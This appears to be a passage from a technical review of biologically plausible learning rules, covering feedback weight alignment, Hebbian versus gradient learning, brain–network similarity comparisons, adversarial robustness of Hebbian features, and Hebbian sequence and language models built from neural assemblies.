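All the accurate methods so far depend on matching feedback weights, so researchers have looked for local rules that produce the match. The simplest is the Kolen–Pollack rule, which gives a forward weight and its feedback partner the same change and lets both decay by the same fraction γ:

new difference between the weights = (1 − γ) × old difference

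With γ at 0.005, less than 1% of the initial difference remains after 1,000 steps. The method's weakness is that it assumes two separate synapses always make the same change. In *Spike-based alignment learning solves the weight transport problem*, Gierlich, Baumbach and colleagues (2026) object that this only replaces the transport of weights with the transport of weight changes.

Guerguiev, Kording and Richards (2019) got around this in *Spike-based causal inference for weight alignment* by using the fact that a neuron either fires or doesn't. They compared moments when a neuron barely reached its threshold with moments when it barely missed, to work out how much its spikes affect the next neuron and therefore what the feedback weight should be. Their networks outperformed feedback alignment on CIFAR-10 and three other image datasets. According to Gierlich and colleagues, though, the method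 needs separate periods of controlled stimulation, and each neuron has to store several extra quantities.

Gierlich and colleagues, at the University of Bern and partner institutions, proposed a simpler rule in July 2026, called spike-based alignment learning. Suppose neurons A and B excite each other, and the connection from A to B is the stronger one. When random fluctuations make the neurons fire, B tends to follow A more quickly than A follows B. Each of the two synapses has access to both neurons' spikes, so this imbalance is available locally. The rule is the reverse of ordinary spike-timing plasticity:

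- If the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving neuron, the connection weakens.
- If it fires shortly after, the connection strengthens.

The stronger connection then weakens and the weaker one strengthens until the two effects balance. If both connections can change, they converge to their average, but if only the feedback connection follows the rule, it converges to the forward weight. The method depends on noise, which engineers usually try to remove, because without it a weak connection would rarely have a visible effect on spike timing.

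In one test, seven spiking neurons learned a probability distribution with a form of contrastive Hebbian learning. Random mismatches between paired weights impaired learning, and the alignment rule restored it. The Kolen–Pollack rule did worse than the alignment rule, and with small mismatches it did worse than no correction, because weight decay gradually erased what the network had learned.

The evidence is more limited for photographs and house numbers. The network had two convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, and the alignment rule set the feedback weights only for the fully connected layers. A separate spiking network computed those weights before each pass through the training images. Ordinary gradient descent trained the forward weights. On CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and the house numbers, backpropagation was the most accurate and feedback alignment the least. The three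 methods for matching the weights fell between them, with spike-based alignment slightly ahead of the other two.

Speed does not seem to be an obstacle. Gierlich and colleagues estimate that the alignment phase would take 320 seconds, while a visual system would need about 5,000 seconds to process 50,000 images. In the University of Bern's September 2026 press release, *Novel learning mechanism for brain-inspired networks*, senior researcher Mihai Petrovici says, "Our goal is not to replace backpropagation on conventional computers." The intended uses are brain models and brain-like chips, where moving information over long distances takes substantial resources.

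### Positive and negative errors in separate neurons

Matching weights don't solve every problem. Error signals can be negative, but firing rates can't, and biological neurons generally obey Dale's constraint, which means that all of a neuron's outgoing connections excite or all of them inhibit. Abel and Ullman represent each error as the difference between two nonnegative activities:

change in weight = η × input × (activity for increases − activity for decreases)

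An error signal of −2, for example, could be represented by activities of 0 and 2, or of 5 and 7. The two activities travel down the network separately, through the same weights. Because backpropagation computes weighted sums, the difference between the two results is the weighted sum of the differences. The resulting update therefore equals backpropagation's, provided the forward and feedback weights match and the same hidden neurons are switched on in both pathways.

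Abel and Ullman gave corresponding connections equal updates, which preserve a match between their weights but don't create one. When the weights started close to a match, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 56.4%, almost the same as with an exact match. When they started far from one, it was only 41.7%, about the level of a readout on raw pixels. A rule such as spike-based alignment might supply the initial match, but these experiments didn't combine the two.

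### A feedback circuit that forms from random connections

Even methods that learn their feedback weights usually assume that each feedback neuron already has the right partner in the forward pathway. Liao, Ziyin and colleagues (2024) tried to remove this assumption in *How Biological Synapses Self-Assemble Gradient Learning*, later published in *PNAS* in October 2026. Michalowski (2026), in *How artificial neural networks build their own learning machinery*, quotes Liao's motivation: "The brain doesn't have an external designer or architect."

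Their network has a forward stream and a feedback stream, which can have different numbers of neurons. Four sets of connections join neighbouring layers and streams. All four start out random, and all four learn:

| Connections | Input activity is multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Within the forward stream | The signal arriving from the feedback stream |
| Within the feedback stream | The signal arriving from the forward stream |
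| From forward to feedback | The receiving feedback neuron's activity |
| From feedback to forward | The receiving forward neuron's activity |

Each weight also decays slightly. The connections between streams deliver teaching signals without making the receiving neurons fire. In *The Self-Assembling Brain*, a commentary on the work, Huh (2026) points out that these connections effectively follow a plain Hebbian rule, while those within each stream need a third signal.

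Liao and colleagues proved that the two sets of connections between the streams come to match if they learn at the same rate. Both receive the same Hebbian product, so decay removes their initial difference, as in the Kolen–Pollack rule. The forward and feedback pathways must also come to agree, but this is unproven. If they do, each forward update, apart from weight decay, equals the gradient step multiplied by a matrix that never turns it by more than 90 degrees. This matrix changes during learning, so the network in effect adapts its own learning rates.

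The experiments used fully connected networks. These were some of the test accuracies:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback alignment | 47.9% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| Kolen–Pollack | 48.2% | 78.2% | 40.3% |
| Self-assembling circuit | 51.9% | 78.5% | 41.5% |
| Backpropagation | 50.4% | 78.2% | 41.0% |

The new circuit beat backpropagation on six of seven image collections, but by small margins, and these tests barely distinguish the methods. Even fixed random feedback came within three points of backpropagation on these three collections. The 51.9% on CIFAR-10 is about what Illing and colleagues got from an untrained hidden layer, although their layer was larger and connected to patches. The self-assembling circuit also performed best when its feedback stream had five to eight times as many weights as its forward stream.

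When only the forward weights could learn, the network reached about 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10, no better than a linear model. Letting the connections from feedback to forward learn as well raised accuracy to about 46%, and letting all four sets of connections learn raised it to the level of backpropagation. The self-organised feedback therefore helped the network learn.

Depth is the main unsolved problem. Huh notes that small mismatches between the pathways compound from layer to layer, and Liao and colleagues show a run with four hidden layers that became unstable. The feedback stream also lacks information about which forward neurons are active, so it passes errors through inactive neurons as if they were active. This may matter little on small image tasks but much more on other tasks.

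### Hebbian learning or gradient descent?

Whether these successes count for Hebbian learning depends partly on what each rule multiplies the input activity by.

| Method | Input activity is multiplied by | Receiving neuron's own activity used? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward and noise | Reward × the neuron's random deviation | Only the deviation |
| Forward-forward | Output × one number per layer | Yes |
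| Counterstream network | Output × reward | Yes |
| Contrastive Hebbian, equilibrium propagation | Output, with opposite signs in two states | Yes |
| Predictive coding | Activity − prediction | Only the difference |
| Feedback alignment | Error sent through random weights | No |
| Self-assembling circuit, forward weights | Signal from the feedback stream | No |

The case for Hebbian learning is that synapses need no new kind of machinery. They detect coincidences between local signals, as in Hebb's postulate, and the surrounding circuit makes those coincidences useful. Contrastive Hebbian learning does this with only Hebbian and anti-Hebbian steps. In the self-assembling circuit, a plain Hebbian rule also helps build the feedback route. On this view, Hebbian synapses can perform gradient descent when they are in the right circuit.

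The case for gradient descent is that accuracy mostly increases with how closely the updates follow the gradient. Matching the feedback weights to the forward weights works better than random feedback, and starting with a bad mismatch makes Abel and Ullman's otherwise successful network fail. Nudging works better than clamping on the harder task, and the self-assembling circuit becomes unstable when its pathways no longer match. The Hebbian rule already multiplies by the input. Liao and colleagues insist that the second factor must come from feedback, because a neuron's own response to its input produces only "non-informative arbitrary self-strengthening", which fairly describes the plain Hebbian rule in a hidden layer.

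The second case better explains why these networks learn. The Hebbian form describes how a synapse could apply a teaching signal, but the signal is what makes it possible to train hidden layers for a task. Results like the one on ImageNet are therefore evidence that local mechanisms can approximate gradient descent, not that correlation alone can replace it.

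## Whether different rules produce different representations

Two networks can produce the same outputs while their hidden layers encode the inputs differently. These differences can affect how well a network performs on new tasks and damaged inputs. They might also help researchers identify the brain's learning rule, because neural activity is easier to record than changes in synapses.

### Comparing similarity matrices

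A network's neurons have no one-to-one match with the neurons of a brain, or even with those of another network. Representational similarity analysis doesn't need such a match, because it measures how similar the responses to different inputs are within each system, then compares those similarities between systems.

1. Show both systems the same images, and record each system's pattern of activity for every image.
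2. Within each system, measure how much the patterns for every pair of images differ. A common measure is 1 minus the correlation between the two patterns, which runs from 0 for patterns of the same shape to 2 for opposite ones.
3. Collect these differences in a matrix. With 720 images, it covers 258,840 pairs.
4. Correlate the two systems' matrices. A score of 1 means that both rank the pairs in the same order, and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated.

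A high score does not prove that the systems use the same features, because both might be sorting the images by something as simple as brightness. It also does not identify the learning rule, since different networks can arrive at similar matrices. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, compared nine network designs with a high-level visual area of the human brain. All nine matched it well after the researchers trained them and fitted their features to the brain data. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) describes how to check such comparisons by simulating data from each candidate model and testing whether the method identifies the model that produced them.

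The score also depends on how researchers prepare the data. Brain scanners measure activity in voxels, small cubes of tissue. Suppose two images evoke the patterns (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0) in three voxels. The correlation is −1, so the difference is 2, the largest possible. If the third voxel instead responds with 10 to every image, the patterns become (1, −1, 10) and (−1, 1, 10). The correlation rises to 0.94 and the difference falls to 0.06. Subtracting each voxel's average response across images restores the original result.

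### A space of rules on one small task

*Characterizing emergent representations in a space of candidate learning rules* (Cao, Summerfield and Saxe, 2020) compared many rules on the same task. A linear network with 32 hidden neurons learned which of 15 properties, such as having roots or being able to fly, belong to each of eight items. The items form a hierarchy that divides into plants and animals, then into trees, flowers, birds and fish, and finally into single kinds such as oak and pine.

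Two numbers define each rule. One is the strength of the feedback in contrastive Hebbian learning, which supplies the error-driven part of the rule. The other, s, is the strength of an added Hebbian term in the first layer:

change in first-layer weight = error-driven change + s × (input × output − output² × weight)

The term in brackets is Oja's rule. For negative s, Cao and colleagues replaced it with a plain Hebbian product, scaled down as the weights grow. The second layer learns only from the error-driven part. The error-driven change in the first layer equals the gradient step at any feedback strength, because the network makes only one backward sweep. The feedback strength directly alters only the second layer's rule.

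| Rule | Feedback | s | Hidden layer after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Near 0 | 0 | Follows the hierarchy |
| Contrastive Hebbian | 1 | 0 | Emphasises fine distinctions |
| Quasi-predictive coding | −1 | 0 | Emphasises broad distinctions |
| Strongly Hebbian | Near 0 | Positive | Loses the hierarchy |
| Strongly anti-Hebbian | Near 0 | Negative | Separates only broad categories |

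The inputs are one-hot: each item turns on only one of eight input neurons, so an oak's input is as different from a pine's as from a salmon's. If the hidden layer represents oaks and pines as similar, the similarity must come from the targets. As with whitened inputs, Oja's rule has no preferred direction.

Most of the rules reached zero training error, including the strongly Hebbian ones. The error-driven term was responsible, since the Hebbian term does not use the targets. The "Hebbian" networks in this study were trained with both terms, so their accuracy is not evidence that purely Hebbian hidden layers can learn the task.

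A network trained by gradient descent first learned to distinguish plants from animals, then learned intermediate categories, and finally individual kinds. Its error fell in distinct stages, and it made temporary mistakes like those of a child who thinks worms have bones because most familiar animals do. Rules close to gradient descent shared these features, as did contrastive Hebbian learning and rules with a modest Hebbian term. Strongly Hebbian rules learned quickly but did not progress from broad categories to finer ones. Children generally learn broad categories first, so Cao and colleagues consider very strong Hebbian learning inconsistent with how children acquire such knowledge. The evidence narrows the choice to a range of rules but does not single out gradient descent.

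The hidden layer also determines how the network generalises. Suppose the network learns that an oak has a new property by changing only the weights from the hidden layer to a new output neuron. If those weights start at zero, they end up proportional to the oak's hidden activity, so the new neuron's response to any other item depends on the dot product of the two items' hidden patterns. If the oak's pattern has a dot product of 4 with itself, 3 with the pine's and 0 with the salmon's, the network predicts the property with a strength of 1 for the oak, 0.75 for the pine and 0 for the salmon. Networks trained by gradient descent first extended a new property to every item, and later mainly to close relatives. With full feedback and a slight anti-Hebbian term (s = −0.001), oak and pine acquired opposing patterns, so the network generalised against the hierarchy. A network whose hidden layer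 has lost the hierarchy has no basis for extending the property to pines rather than salmon.

To see what shaped the hidden layer, Cao and colleagues added up the sizes of the first-layer changes from each term. The error-driven term dominated near gradient descent, and the Hebbian term dominated when s was large. They do not claim that Hebbian learning can never go from broad to fine. Real oaks look more like pines than like salmon, and a Hebbian rule could learn a hierarchy already present in its inputs. The experiment deliberately limits similarity to the targets to show what the rules do without such a hierarchy in the inputs.

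### The dispute over early visual cortex

Comparing networks with brain recordings is a more direct test, but a series of papers from 2026 shows how easily it can go wrong. *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (Leutenegger, May 2026) compared small convolutional networks, as they learned CIFAR-10, with brain scans of three people looking at 720 pictures. Training by backpropagation lowered the networks' similarity to the primary visual cortex (V1) by 0.080, while predictive coding and a rule based on spike timing lowered it by about half as much. The paper concluded that local rules preserve more brain-like structure.

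In August, a correction withdrew that conclusion. The networks used batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's activity using its mean and spread. During testing, these values should be the ones stored in training, but a programming error made the predictive-coding and spike-timing networks recalculate them from each batch of test images. This removed the drift in activity that the study was meant to measure. In a rerun with a fixed choice of layer, repairing the error changed the effect of training on similarity from +0.001 to −0.040 for predictive coding and from +0.004 to −0.018 for the spike-timing rule. Backpropagation stayed at −0.031. Predictive coding therefore lost more similarity than backpropagation, while the spike-timing rule still lost less.

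Even the repaired result is weak evidence about predictive coding itself. In this implementation, the first layer's filters changed by only about 2% of their original size in 40 passes through the data, and the third layer's did not change. Leutenegger suspects that the stored normalisation values, rather than the learned weights, produced most of the loss.

Image size was another problem, because the untrained network is more similar to V1 than the backpropagation-trained network at 224 pixels but not at the training size of 32. Leutenegger's *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (2026) reports results at both sizes. The accuracies in the table come from *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, which tested one network for each rule.

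| Network | CIFAR-10 accuracy | V1 similarity, 32 pixels | V1 similarity, 224 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10.0% | 0.045 | 0.053 |
| Backpropagation | 75.0% | 0.046 | 0.023 |
| Spike timing | 57.4% | 0.042 | 0.027 |
| Predictive coding | 56.7% | 0.019 | 0.012 |
| Feedback alignment | 38.8% | 0.015 | 0.009 |

The networks' accuracies differ so much that any difference in similarity could reflect how much a network had learned rather than which rule it used. In the spike-timing and predictive-coding networks, backpropagation trained the layers above the convolutional ones, so the local rules alone didn't produce those networks' accuracies.

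All these scores are tiny, partly because the brain data are noisy. One person's matrix correlated at only 0.051 with the average of the other two. Average brightness, a single number per image, scored 0.054, as much as the best network.

In November, Leutenegger's *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026) traced the untrained network's lead at 224 pixels to a shared response like the one in the three-voxel example. The original analysis had standardised each voxel over the whole experiment, but the 720 pictures all came from one session per person, so a response common to that session remained. Removing it cut the lead from 0.030 to 0.005. When the shared response is left in, differences between images mostly reflect how strongly each image drives the whole brain area. The untrained network's matrix had more of this structure than the trained one's, which raised its score.

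Leutenegger then analyzed a second set of scans, from eight people who had viewed 515 natural scenes. The trained network was ahead when the data were prepared in the standard way. Leutenegger had predicted that leaving the shared response in would reverse this, and it did. The untrained network then led by 0.116, and it was ahead in all eight people.

The November paper also repeated the comparison in 28 ways. On the first collection, five analyses clearly favoured the untrained network, nine favoured the one trained by backpropagation and 14 were inconclusive. On the second, with standard preparation, none favoured the untrained network and 13 favoured the trained one.

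A different method gave more consistent results. It predicts each voxel's response from a weighted sum of the network's features, so a constant response in a voxel cannot affect the score. Backpropagation scored higher than the untrained network on both collections, and higher than the other three rules on the first. But a simple description of each image's brightness and contrast predicted V1 responses better than any of the networks. On the second collection, this description scored 0.417, compared with 0.395 for backpropagation and 0.342 for the untrained network.

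According to notes added to the earlier papers, even whether training reduces similarity to V1 depends on the analysis. When the network's activities are standardised, the network trained by backpropagation scores 0.011 higher than the untrained one. The result for the lateral occipital complex, the object-selective area, is more consistent: backpropagation beat no training in every analysis of the first collection, though not always by a clear margin. There is therefore no good evidence that local rules preserve more of V1's structure than backpropagation does. V1 is also a poor place to look for the effects of a learning rule, because brightness and contrast alone score higher than every network.

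### Predictive networks trained level by level

A larger experiment tested whether a network can become brain-like without error signals that cross all its layers. In *Local learning is all you need*, Gütlin, Auksztulewicz and Doerig (2026) built networks as stacks of levels, each of which compresses its input and predicts what will come next. The networks learned from unlabeled videos. In the local version, each level learned only from its own prediction error, with no gradient passing between levels. Other versions had the same architecture but were trained with ordinary backpropagation or were left untrained.

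The researchers compared the networks with scans of seven visual regions in people viewing the same 515 scenes that Leutenegger used. They adjusted the weight of each network's features to fit the brain data. The local version matched the brain significantly better than two standard vision networks, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-tiny, in seven of 14 comparisons, and significantly worse in none. The two versions that let gradients cross levels matched it better in 16 of 28 such comparisons and worse in two. All the trained versions matched the brain better than PredNet, an older predictive network, but the untrained version did not.

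How each level used its predictions mattered more than whether gradients crossed levels. Two further local versions subtracted the prediction from the input, as classic predictive coding does, and the standard networks beat them in 21 of 28 comparisons. Local learning did have an advantage in the top-down part of the network. This part explained brain activity that the bottom-up part did not, and in three of the seven regions it explained more than the top-down part of the fully backpropagated network.

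"Local" here means that gradients stop at the boundary between levels, while ordinary gradient descent still trains the layers within each level. Despite the title, then, these results don't support Hebbian learning in particular. The local version was also somewhat less accurate. On a standard test of recognising actions in videos, a linear readout scored 27% on the local version and 30% on the fully backpropagated one, compared with 34% and 46% for the two standard networks.

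### Noise and adversarial images

Damaged inputs can reveal differences between representations that ordinary test accuracy does not show. In *SoftHebb*, Moraitis, Toichkin and colleagues (2021) reported that Hebbian features resist random noise and adversarial attacks much better than features learned by backpropagation. In an adversarial attack, someone alters an image slightly to make a network misclassify it.

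They tested networks with one hidden layer of 2,000 neurons on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The attack, projected gradient descent, works as follows.

1. Compute the gradient of the network's error with respect to the pixels instead of the weights.
2. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the error.
3. If any pixel has moved further from its original value than a fixed limit, bring it back to the limit. Then repeat.

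The attacker knows all the network's weights. On MNIST, where brightness runs from 0 to 255, a limit of 16 was enough to lower the backpropagation network's accuracy to about 50%, although the changes were hardly visible. SoftHebb's accuracy fell that far only at a limit of about 64. At that limit the changes were obvious, and the backpropagation network got nothing right. Some of the images that fooled SoftHebb had changed class, such as a 4 that now looked like a 0.

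SoftHebb may be more robust because each neuron's weights approach the average of the images it responds to most strongly, so an attacker has to make an image resemble a different average. Backpropagation can also leave large weights on the blank edges of MNIST images, which an attacker could exploit. Learning averages can't be the whole explanation, because K-means, a standard clustering method that also learns them, was less robust than SoftHebb, although Moraitis and colleagues made that comparison with only 100 neurons. Principal components also did worse than SoftHebb. When they gave the backpropagation network SoftHebb's softmax function in its hidden layer, it was still less robust than SoftHebb.

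These controls make it likely that the learned features contribute to the robustness. The main comparison is still weak, because the backpropagation network had no defence. The usual defence is to include attacked images in training, and the experiment doesn't show that Hebbian features would beat a network trained that way. An untrained hidden layer would be another useful control. Both image collections are easy, and robustness in a single wide layer on MNIST may not carry over to deep networks on photographs.

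### How much information a layer keeps

A representation can also differ in how much it retains beyond what the task needs. In their study of video clips, Inoue and colleagues measured this with a ratio that they treat as a cost:

cost = information kept about the hidden activity ÷ information about the label

To calculate it, the researchers froze each trained network and added a noisy layer that learned to compress the hidden activity while still predicting the label. If that layer kept 12 bits about the hidden activity and 4 bits about the label, the value would be 12/4, or 3. A lower value means less surplus information.

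The Hebbian rule makes the neurons in a layer share out the input. Each weight changes in proportion to the neuron's activity times the part of the input that the whole layer does not yet account for:

change in weight = η × output × (input − layer's reconstruction of the input)

The reconstruction is the sum of each neuron's output times its weights, taken over all neurons in the layer. Once some neurons account for an input, little remains for the others to learn.

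In the main comparisons, the Hebbian networks had a lower cost than equally sparse networks trained by backpropagation or a form of target propagation. However, the Hebbian weights could not be negative, and shallow backpropagation networks with the same constraint reached a similar cost. Much of the reduction may therefore come from the constraint rather than the Hebbian rule. Inoue and colleagues present the ratio as a stand-in for biological cost, not a measurement of the energy a brain would use.

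## Sequences and language

Most of the experiments so far treated each input separately. In language, the order of the inputs carries much of the meaning, so a network has to learn what follows what.

### A Hebbian rule with a time lag

A Hopfield network stores a pattern by multiplying the activities of two neurons at the same moment. To store a sequence, the rule multiplies activities one step apart:

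change in weight = (1/N) × sending activity now × receiving activity at the next step

N is again the number of neurons, and each neuron's state is 1 or −1. The sending neuron is active first, as Hebb's postulate requires. During recall, all the neurons update together, each taking the sign of the weighted sum of its inputs.

Tang, Barron and Bogacz (2023) explain in *Sequential Memory with Temporal Predictive Coding* that recall amounts to taking the dot product of the current state with every stored pattern, then adding up the patterns' successors, each weighted by the dot product for the pattern before it. Suppose four neurons store the sequence A, B, C, with A = (1, 1, 1, 1), B = (1, −1, 1, −1) and C = (1, 1, −1, −1). If the network starts at A, the dot product is 4 with A and 0 with B. Only A's successor contributes, so the network moves to B, and from there to C.

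*Robust computation with rhythmic spike patterns* (2019) traces such networks back to work by Amari in 1972. The weight from one neuron to another differs from the weight in the reverse direction, so Hopfield's energy proof does not apply. This is an advantage because the network should keep changing state instead of settling into one.

Crosstalk limits the length of a sequence as it does the number of separate memories. According to *Long Sequence Hopfield Memory* (Chaudhry, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2023), the limit for recalling a whole random sequence without errors is again about N/(4 ln N) patterns for N neurons, or 13 for 300 neurons. In the paper's simulation with 100 patterns, a 300-neuron network soon stopped following the sequence. Squaring the match with each stored pattern, as in dense associative memories, raises the limit to about 880, and the network then recalled all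 100.

Images of digits resemble one another far more than random patterns do, and Tang and colleagues found that the time-lagged Hebbian rule failed on sequences of only three. An error-correcting version did well:

change in weight = η × sending activity now × (actual next activity − predicted next activity)

This is the delta rule applied over time. It needs no labels, because the next input supplies the target.

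### When the next item depends on an earlier one

Both rules fail when an item has more than one successor. *Learning and replaying spatiotemporal sequences* gives the example ABCBA, in which C follows B first and A follows it later. With the four-neuron patterns above, the time-lagged rule strengthens both transitions equally. At B, the network adds the patterns for A and C and gets a multiple of (2, 2, 0, 0), which leaves the states of the last two neurons undetermined.

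When the same input has two different targets, error correction in a single layer can't learn both, and the best compromise is their average. Tang and colleagues saw this with a sequence in which the same image of a 2 came before a 1 and later before a 3. The single-layer networks recalled a blend of the 1 and the 3.

In language, a word often depends on an earlier word that isn't next to it. In "the keys to the cabinet are", the verb agrees with "keys", not "cabinet". A network could treat every pair or triple of words as a separate item, but a vocabulary of 1,000 words has a million possible pairs and a billion possible triples, and most of them would never occur in training.

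A network can instead use different neurons for the same item in different contexts. Bouhadjar, Wouters and colleagues did this in *Sequence learning, prediction, and replay in networks of spiking neurons* (2022) with sequences such as ADBE and FDBC, where the last letter depends on the first. Their network has 150 excitatory neurons for each letter.

1. Before learning, the letter D activates all 150 of its neurons.
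2. A Hebbian rule strengthens connections from A's neurons to some of the D neurons, and from F's neurons to others. A separate mechanism regulates this growth, which helps to keep the two groups apart.
3. After learning, A primes its own group of about 20 D neurons. When D arrives, they fire first and trigger inhibition that silences the rest.
4. D after A and D after F now have different patterns of activity. The same happens at B, so the network can predict E in one case and C in the other.

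The network also learned six overlapping five-letter sequences. Its predictions do not affect its learning, so the rule uses no teaching signal. However, the network uses separate neurons for each history, so it stores sequences more than it learns rules for producing them, and what it learns about the letter B in one context doesn't carry over to another.

*Learning and replaying spatiotemporal sequences* describes another workaround, which is to learn a clock first. Groups of neurons fire one after another, and the network then associates each moment with an item. The two Bs in ABCBA no longer conflict because they occur at different times. But a clock indicates only how much time has passed, so it doesn't help when "keys" can be three words before its verb in one sentence and eight in another.

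Tang and colleagues solved the problem of the repeated 2 by adding a hidden layer, which learned to predict its own next state and the current image. The layer came to represent the two appearances of a repeated image differently. After training on 1,024 sequences of rotating digits, the network could also rotate letters it had never seen, but it did this poorly when trained on only 16 sequences.

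They call their learning rule Hebbian, but their network, like other predictive coding networks, learns from prediction errors and sends them back through the same weights that carry its predictions.

### How an assembly forms

The most developed attempt to explain language with Hebbian learning is the assembly calculus, which Christos Papadimitriou and colleagues introduced in 2020. An assembly is a set of densely connected neurons that fire together and represent something, such as a word or an object. The idea of assemblies comes from Hebb's book.

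The model has few ingredients. Mitropolsky and Papadimitriou (2025), in *Simulated Language Acquisition in a Biologically Realistic Model of the Brain*, describe a typical version, in which a brain area has a million neurons and any neuron connects to any other with a probability of 1%. All weights start at 1. At each step, only the 1,000 or so neurons with the largest input fire. This cap stands in for inhibition within the area. If one neuron fires just before another to which it connects, the connection strengthens:

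new weight = old weight × (1 + β)

With β at 0.05, a weight doubles after about 14 such coincidences.

Suppose 1,000 neurons that represent the sound of a word fire repeatedly into a second area, where nothing has happened yet.

1. A neuron in the second area receives about 10 connections from the sound neurons on average. By chance, some receive 21 or more, and those neurons win the competition and fire.
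2. The connections from the sound neurons to the winners grow by 5%, so an input of 21 becomes about 22. The winners also excite other neurons in their own area, which adds about 10 to the average neuron's input.
3. A typical winner now has an input of about 32. Some neurons with many connections from both groups reach 35 or more, so they displace many of the winners.
4. The neurons that fire most often gain the most strength and become harder to displace. Eventually the same 1,000 neurons fire every time.

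This process might never settle, because each new set of winners can recruit others. Mitropolsky and Papadimitriou (2023), in *The Architecture of a Biologically Plausible Language Organ*, report that it doesn't settle without Hebbian strengthening. The 2020 work established by proof and simulation that it does settle with strengthening. Firing a reasonably large part of the assembly is then enough to activate the rest, as in a Hopfield network.

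Which neurons join an assembly depends mostly on chance wiring, so although the assembly is useful as a stable label, its neurons are not features suited to a task.

### State machines that learn from every step

Assemblies can form chains that represent sequences. Dabagia, Papadimitriou and Vempala (2023), in *Computation with Sequences of Assemblies in a Model of the Brain*, simulated an area of 1,000 neurons, with 30 active at a time, that learned 20-item sequences from about ten presentations. Linking each item to an assembly in another area roughly halved the number of presentations their proof requires, much as setting the alphabet to a tune makes it easier to learn.

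They also trained networks of assemblies to act as finite state machines, devices that move between a few states according to the symbols they read. One machine checks whether a string of bits contains an even number of zeros. It needs only two main states, "even" and "odd", and each zero switches between them. They trained the network by repeatedly presenting each transition, in which a state and a symbol lead to the next state. A larger machine that recognises multiples of 3 had 33 transitions, and they presented each one 15 times.

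The even-zeros task is a parity problem, which purely Hebbian hidden layers cannot solve in general. Here the trainer makes it easy by activating the correct state at every step. This clamping plays the same role as the intermediate answers that made parity easy for Kim and Suzuki's transformer. Given only the strings and the final answers, a network using the Hebbian rule could not learn to track whether the number of zeros so far is even or odd.

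Dabagia and colleagues also proved that assemblies can carry out any computation that fits within the size of the network. This theorem is about what someone can build from assemblies, and it doesn't imply that a Hebbian rule could learn an arbitrary program from examples of its results.

### Parsing sentences and learning words

The language models built from assemblies start with different amounts of knowledge:

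| Model | Given in advance | Learned by Hebbian strengthening | Language used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parser (2021) | An assembly and grammatical instructions for every word | Links between the words of the current sentence | 100 words, 10 sentence patterns |
| Word learner (2023 and 2025) | Assemblies for sounds, images and actions | Meanings, and whether a word is a noun or a verb | Mostly two-word sentences |
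| Word-order learner (2025) | Word meanings, and who does what in each scene | The order of subject, verb and object | Sentences of two or three words |

*A Biologically Plausible Parser* (Mitropolsky, Collins and Papadimitriou, 2021) gave each word a short program that opens and closes connections between areas. In "the man saw a woman", the word "man" forms an assembly in the subject area. The program for "saw" opens the connections that link the verb to this subject, then opens the object area, where "woman" forms an assembly. Hebbian strengthening records the links, and a separate procedure follows them to recover the structure of the sentence.

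The parser got all 200 test sentences right, at an estimated 0.2 to 0.5 seconds per word. But the researchers had designed it for the ten patterns in the test, and it could not handle one sentence inside another, such as "the man said that…". The result shows that a large Hebbian circuit can reliably run a grammar that researchers have supplied.

The word learner goes further because its two word areas start blank. One has strong connections with an area for images and the other with an area for actions. The learner receives the words "dog jumps" together with a representation of a dog jumping, and the assemblies for the dog and the jump stay active during both words. Nothing indicates which word refers to the dog and which to the jump.

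Repetition resolves the ambiguity. The word "dog" always occurs with the image of a dog, so it forms a stable assembly in the area connected to images. It occurs with different actions, such as jumping and eating, so it forms no stable assembly in the area connected to actions. After "dog" had occurred with seven different verbs, all of its neurons in the image area stayed the same under repeated firing, but only about 30% did in the action area.

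The 2025 version needed about ten sentences per word, and it worked whether nouns or verbs came first. The vocabulary was tiny, with just five nouns and five verbs in one setting in the 2023 paper. In that earlier model, occasionally teaching single words shortened the early stages of training by more than 40%. Word learning suits a Hebbian rule because a word and its meaning reliably occur together, at least for concrete objects and actions. The models do not cover abstract words, which lack this reliable pairing.

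The 2025 model learns word order from sentences paired with scenes in which other circuits have already identified who is acting, what the action is and who is affected. Hearing the sentences strengthens the connections from one role to the next, such as from subject to action. The researchers withheld the sentences for two scenes from training, one with an object and one without. When tested on these scenes, the model produced both sentences in the right order.

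This is generalisation to new sentences, but the task avoids the main weakness of time-lagged learning. Each role occurs only once in a sentence, so the current role determines the next. Questions or commands may put the roles in a different order, but a separate assembly for the grammatical mood stays active throughout the sentence and distinguishes the chains.

The model needed many more sentences to learn word orders that begin with the object. It could not learn these orders or verb-object-subject if fewer than half the training sentences contained an object. Mitropolsky and Papadimitriou note that these three orders are the rarest in the world's languages. The match is intriguing, but the model's areas were chosen by hand, and there could be other explanations for the orders' rarity.

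The 2025 paper leaves next-word prediction and ambiguity to future work, and reports that assembly models have trouble maintaining sequences longer than 20 to 40 items. Researchers therefore can't yet evaluate these models with the tests they use for language models. Assembly models may eventually learn some of the knowledge they are now given in advance. *Beyond Deep Learning* (2026), for example, applies the assembly calculus to segmenting speech and classifying its sounds, which is already done for the word learner.

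Few language models learn entirely by local rules. *Hebbian learning the local structure of language* (Eugenio, 2025) describes one in which a hierarchy of neurons learns to find the words in text without spaces. Correlation is useful for this task because letters within a word occur together more regularly than letters on either side of a word boundary. Finding words is much easier than predicting the next one, which requires the network to use grammar, meaning and facts about the world.

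### Hebbian memory inside trained language models

Hebbian rules have a more practical role in some language models that learn by backpropagation. A standard transformer computes three lists of numbers for each word or piece of a word, called a key, a value and a query. It compares the current query with the keys of all the earlier words and retrieves a mixture of their values. As the text gets longer, the model has to store and compare more keys.

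Linear attention replaces the growing list with a memory matrix of fixed size. In its simplest form, which *FG²-GDN* (2026) sets out, each new word changes the matrix by

change in weight = key entry × value entry

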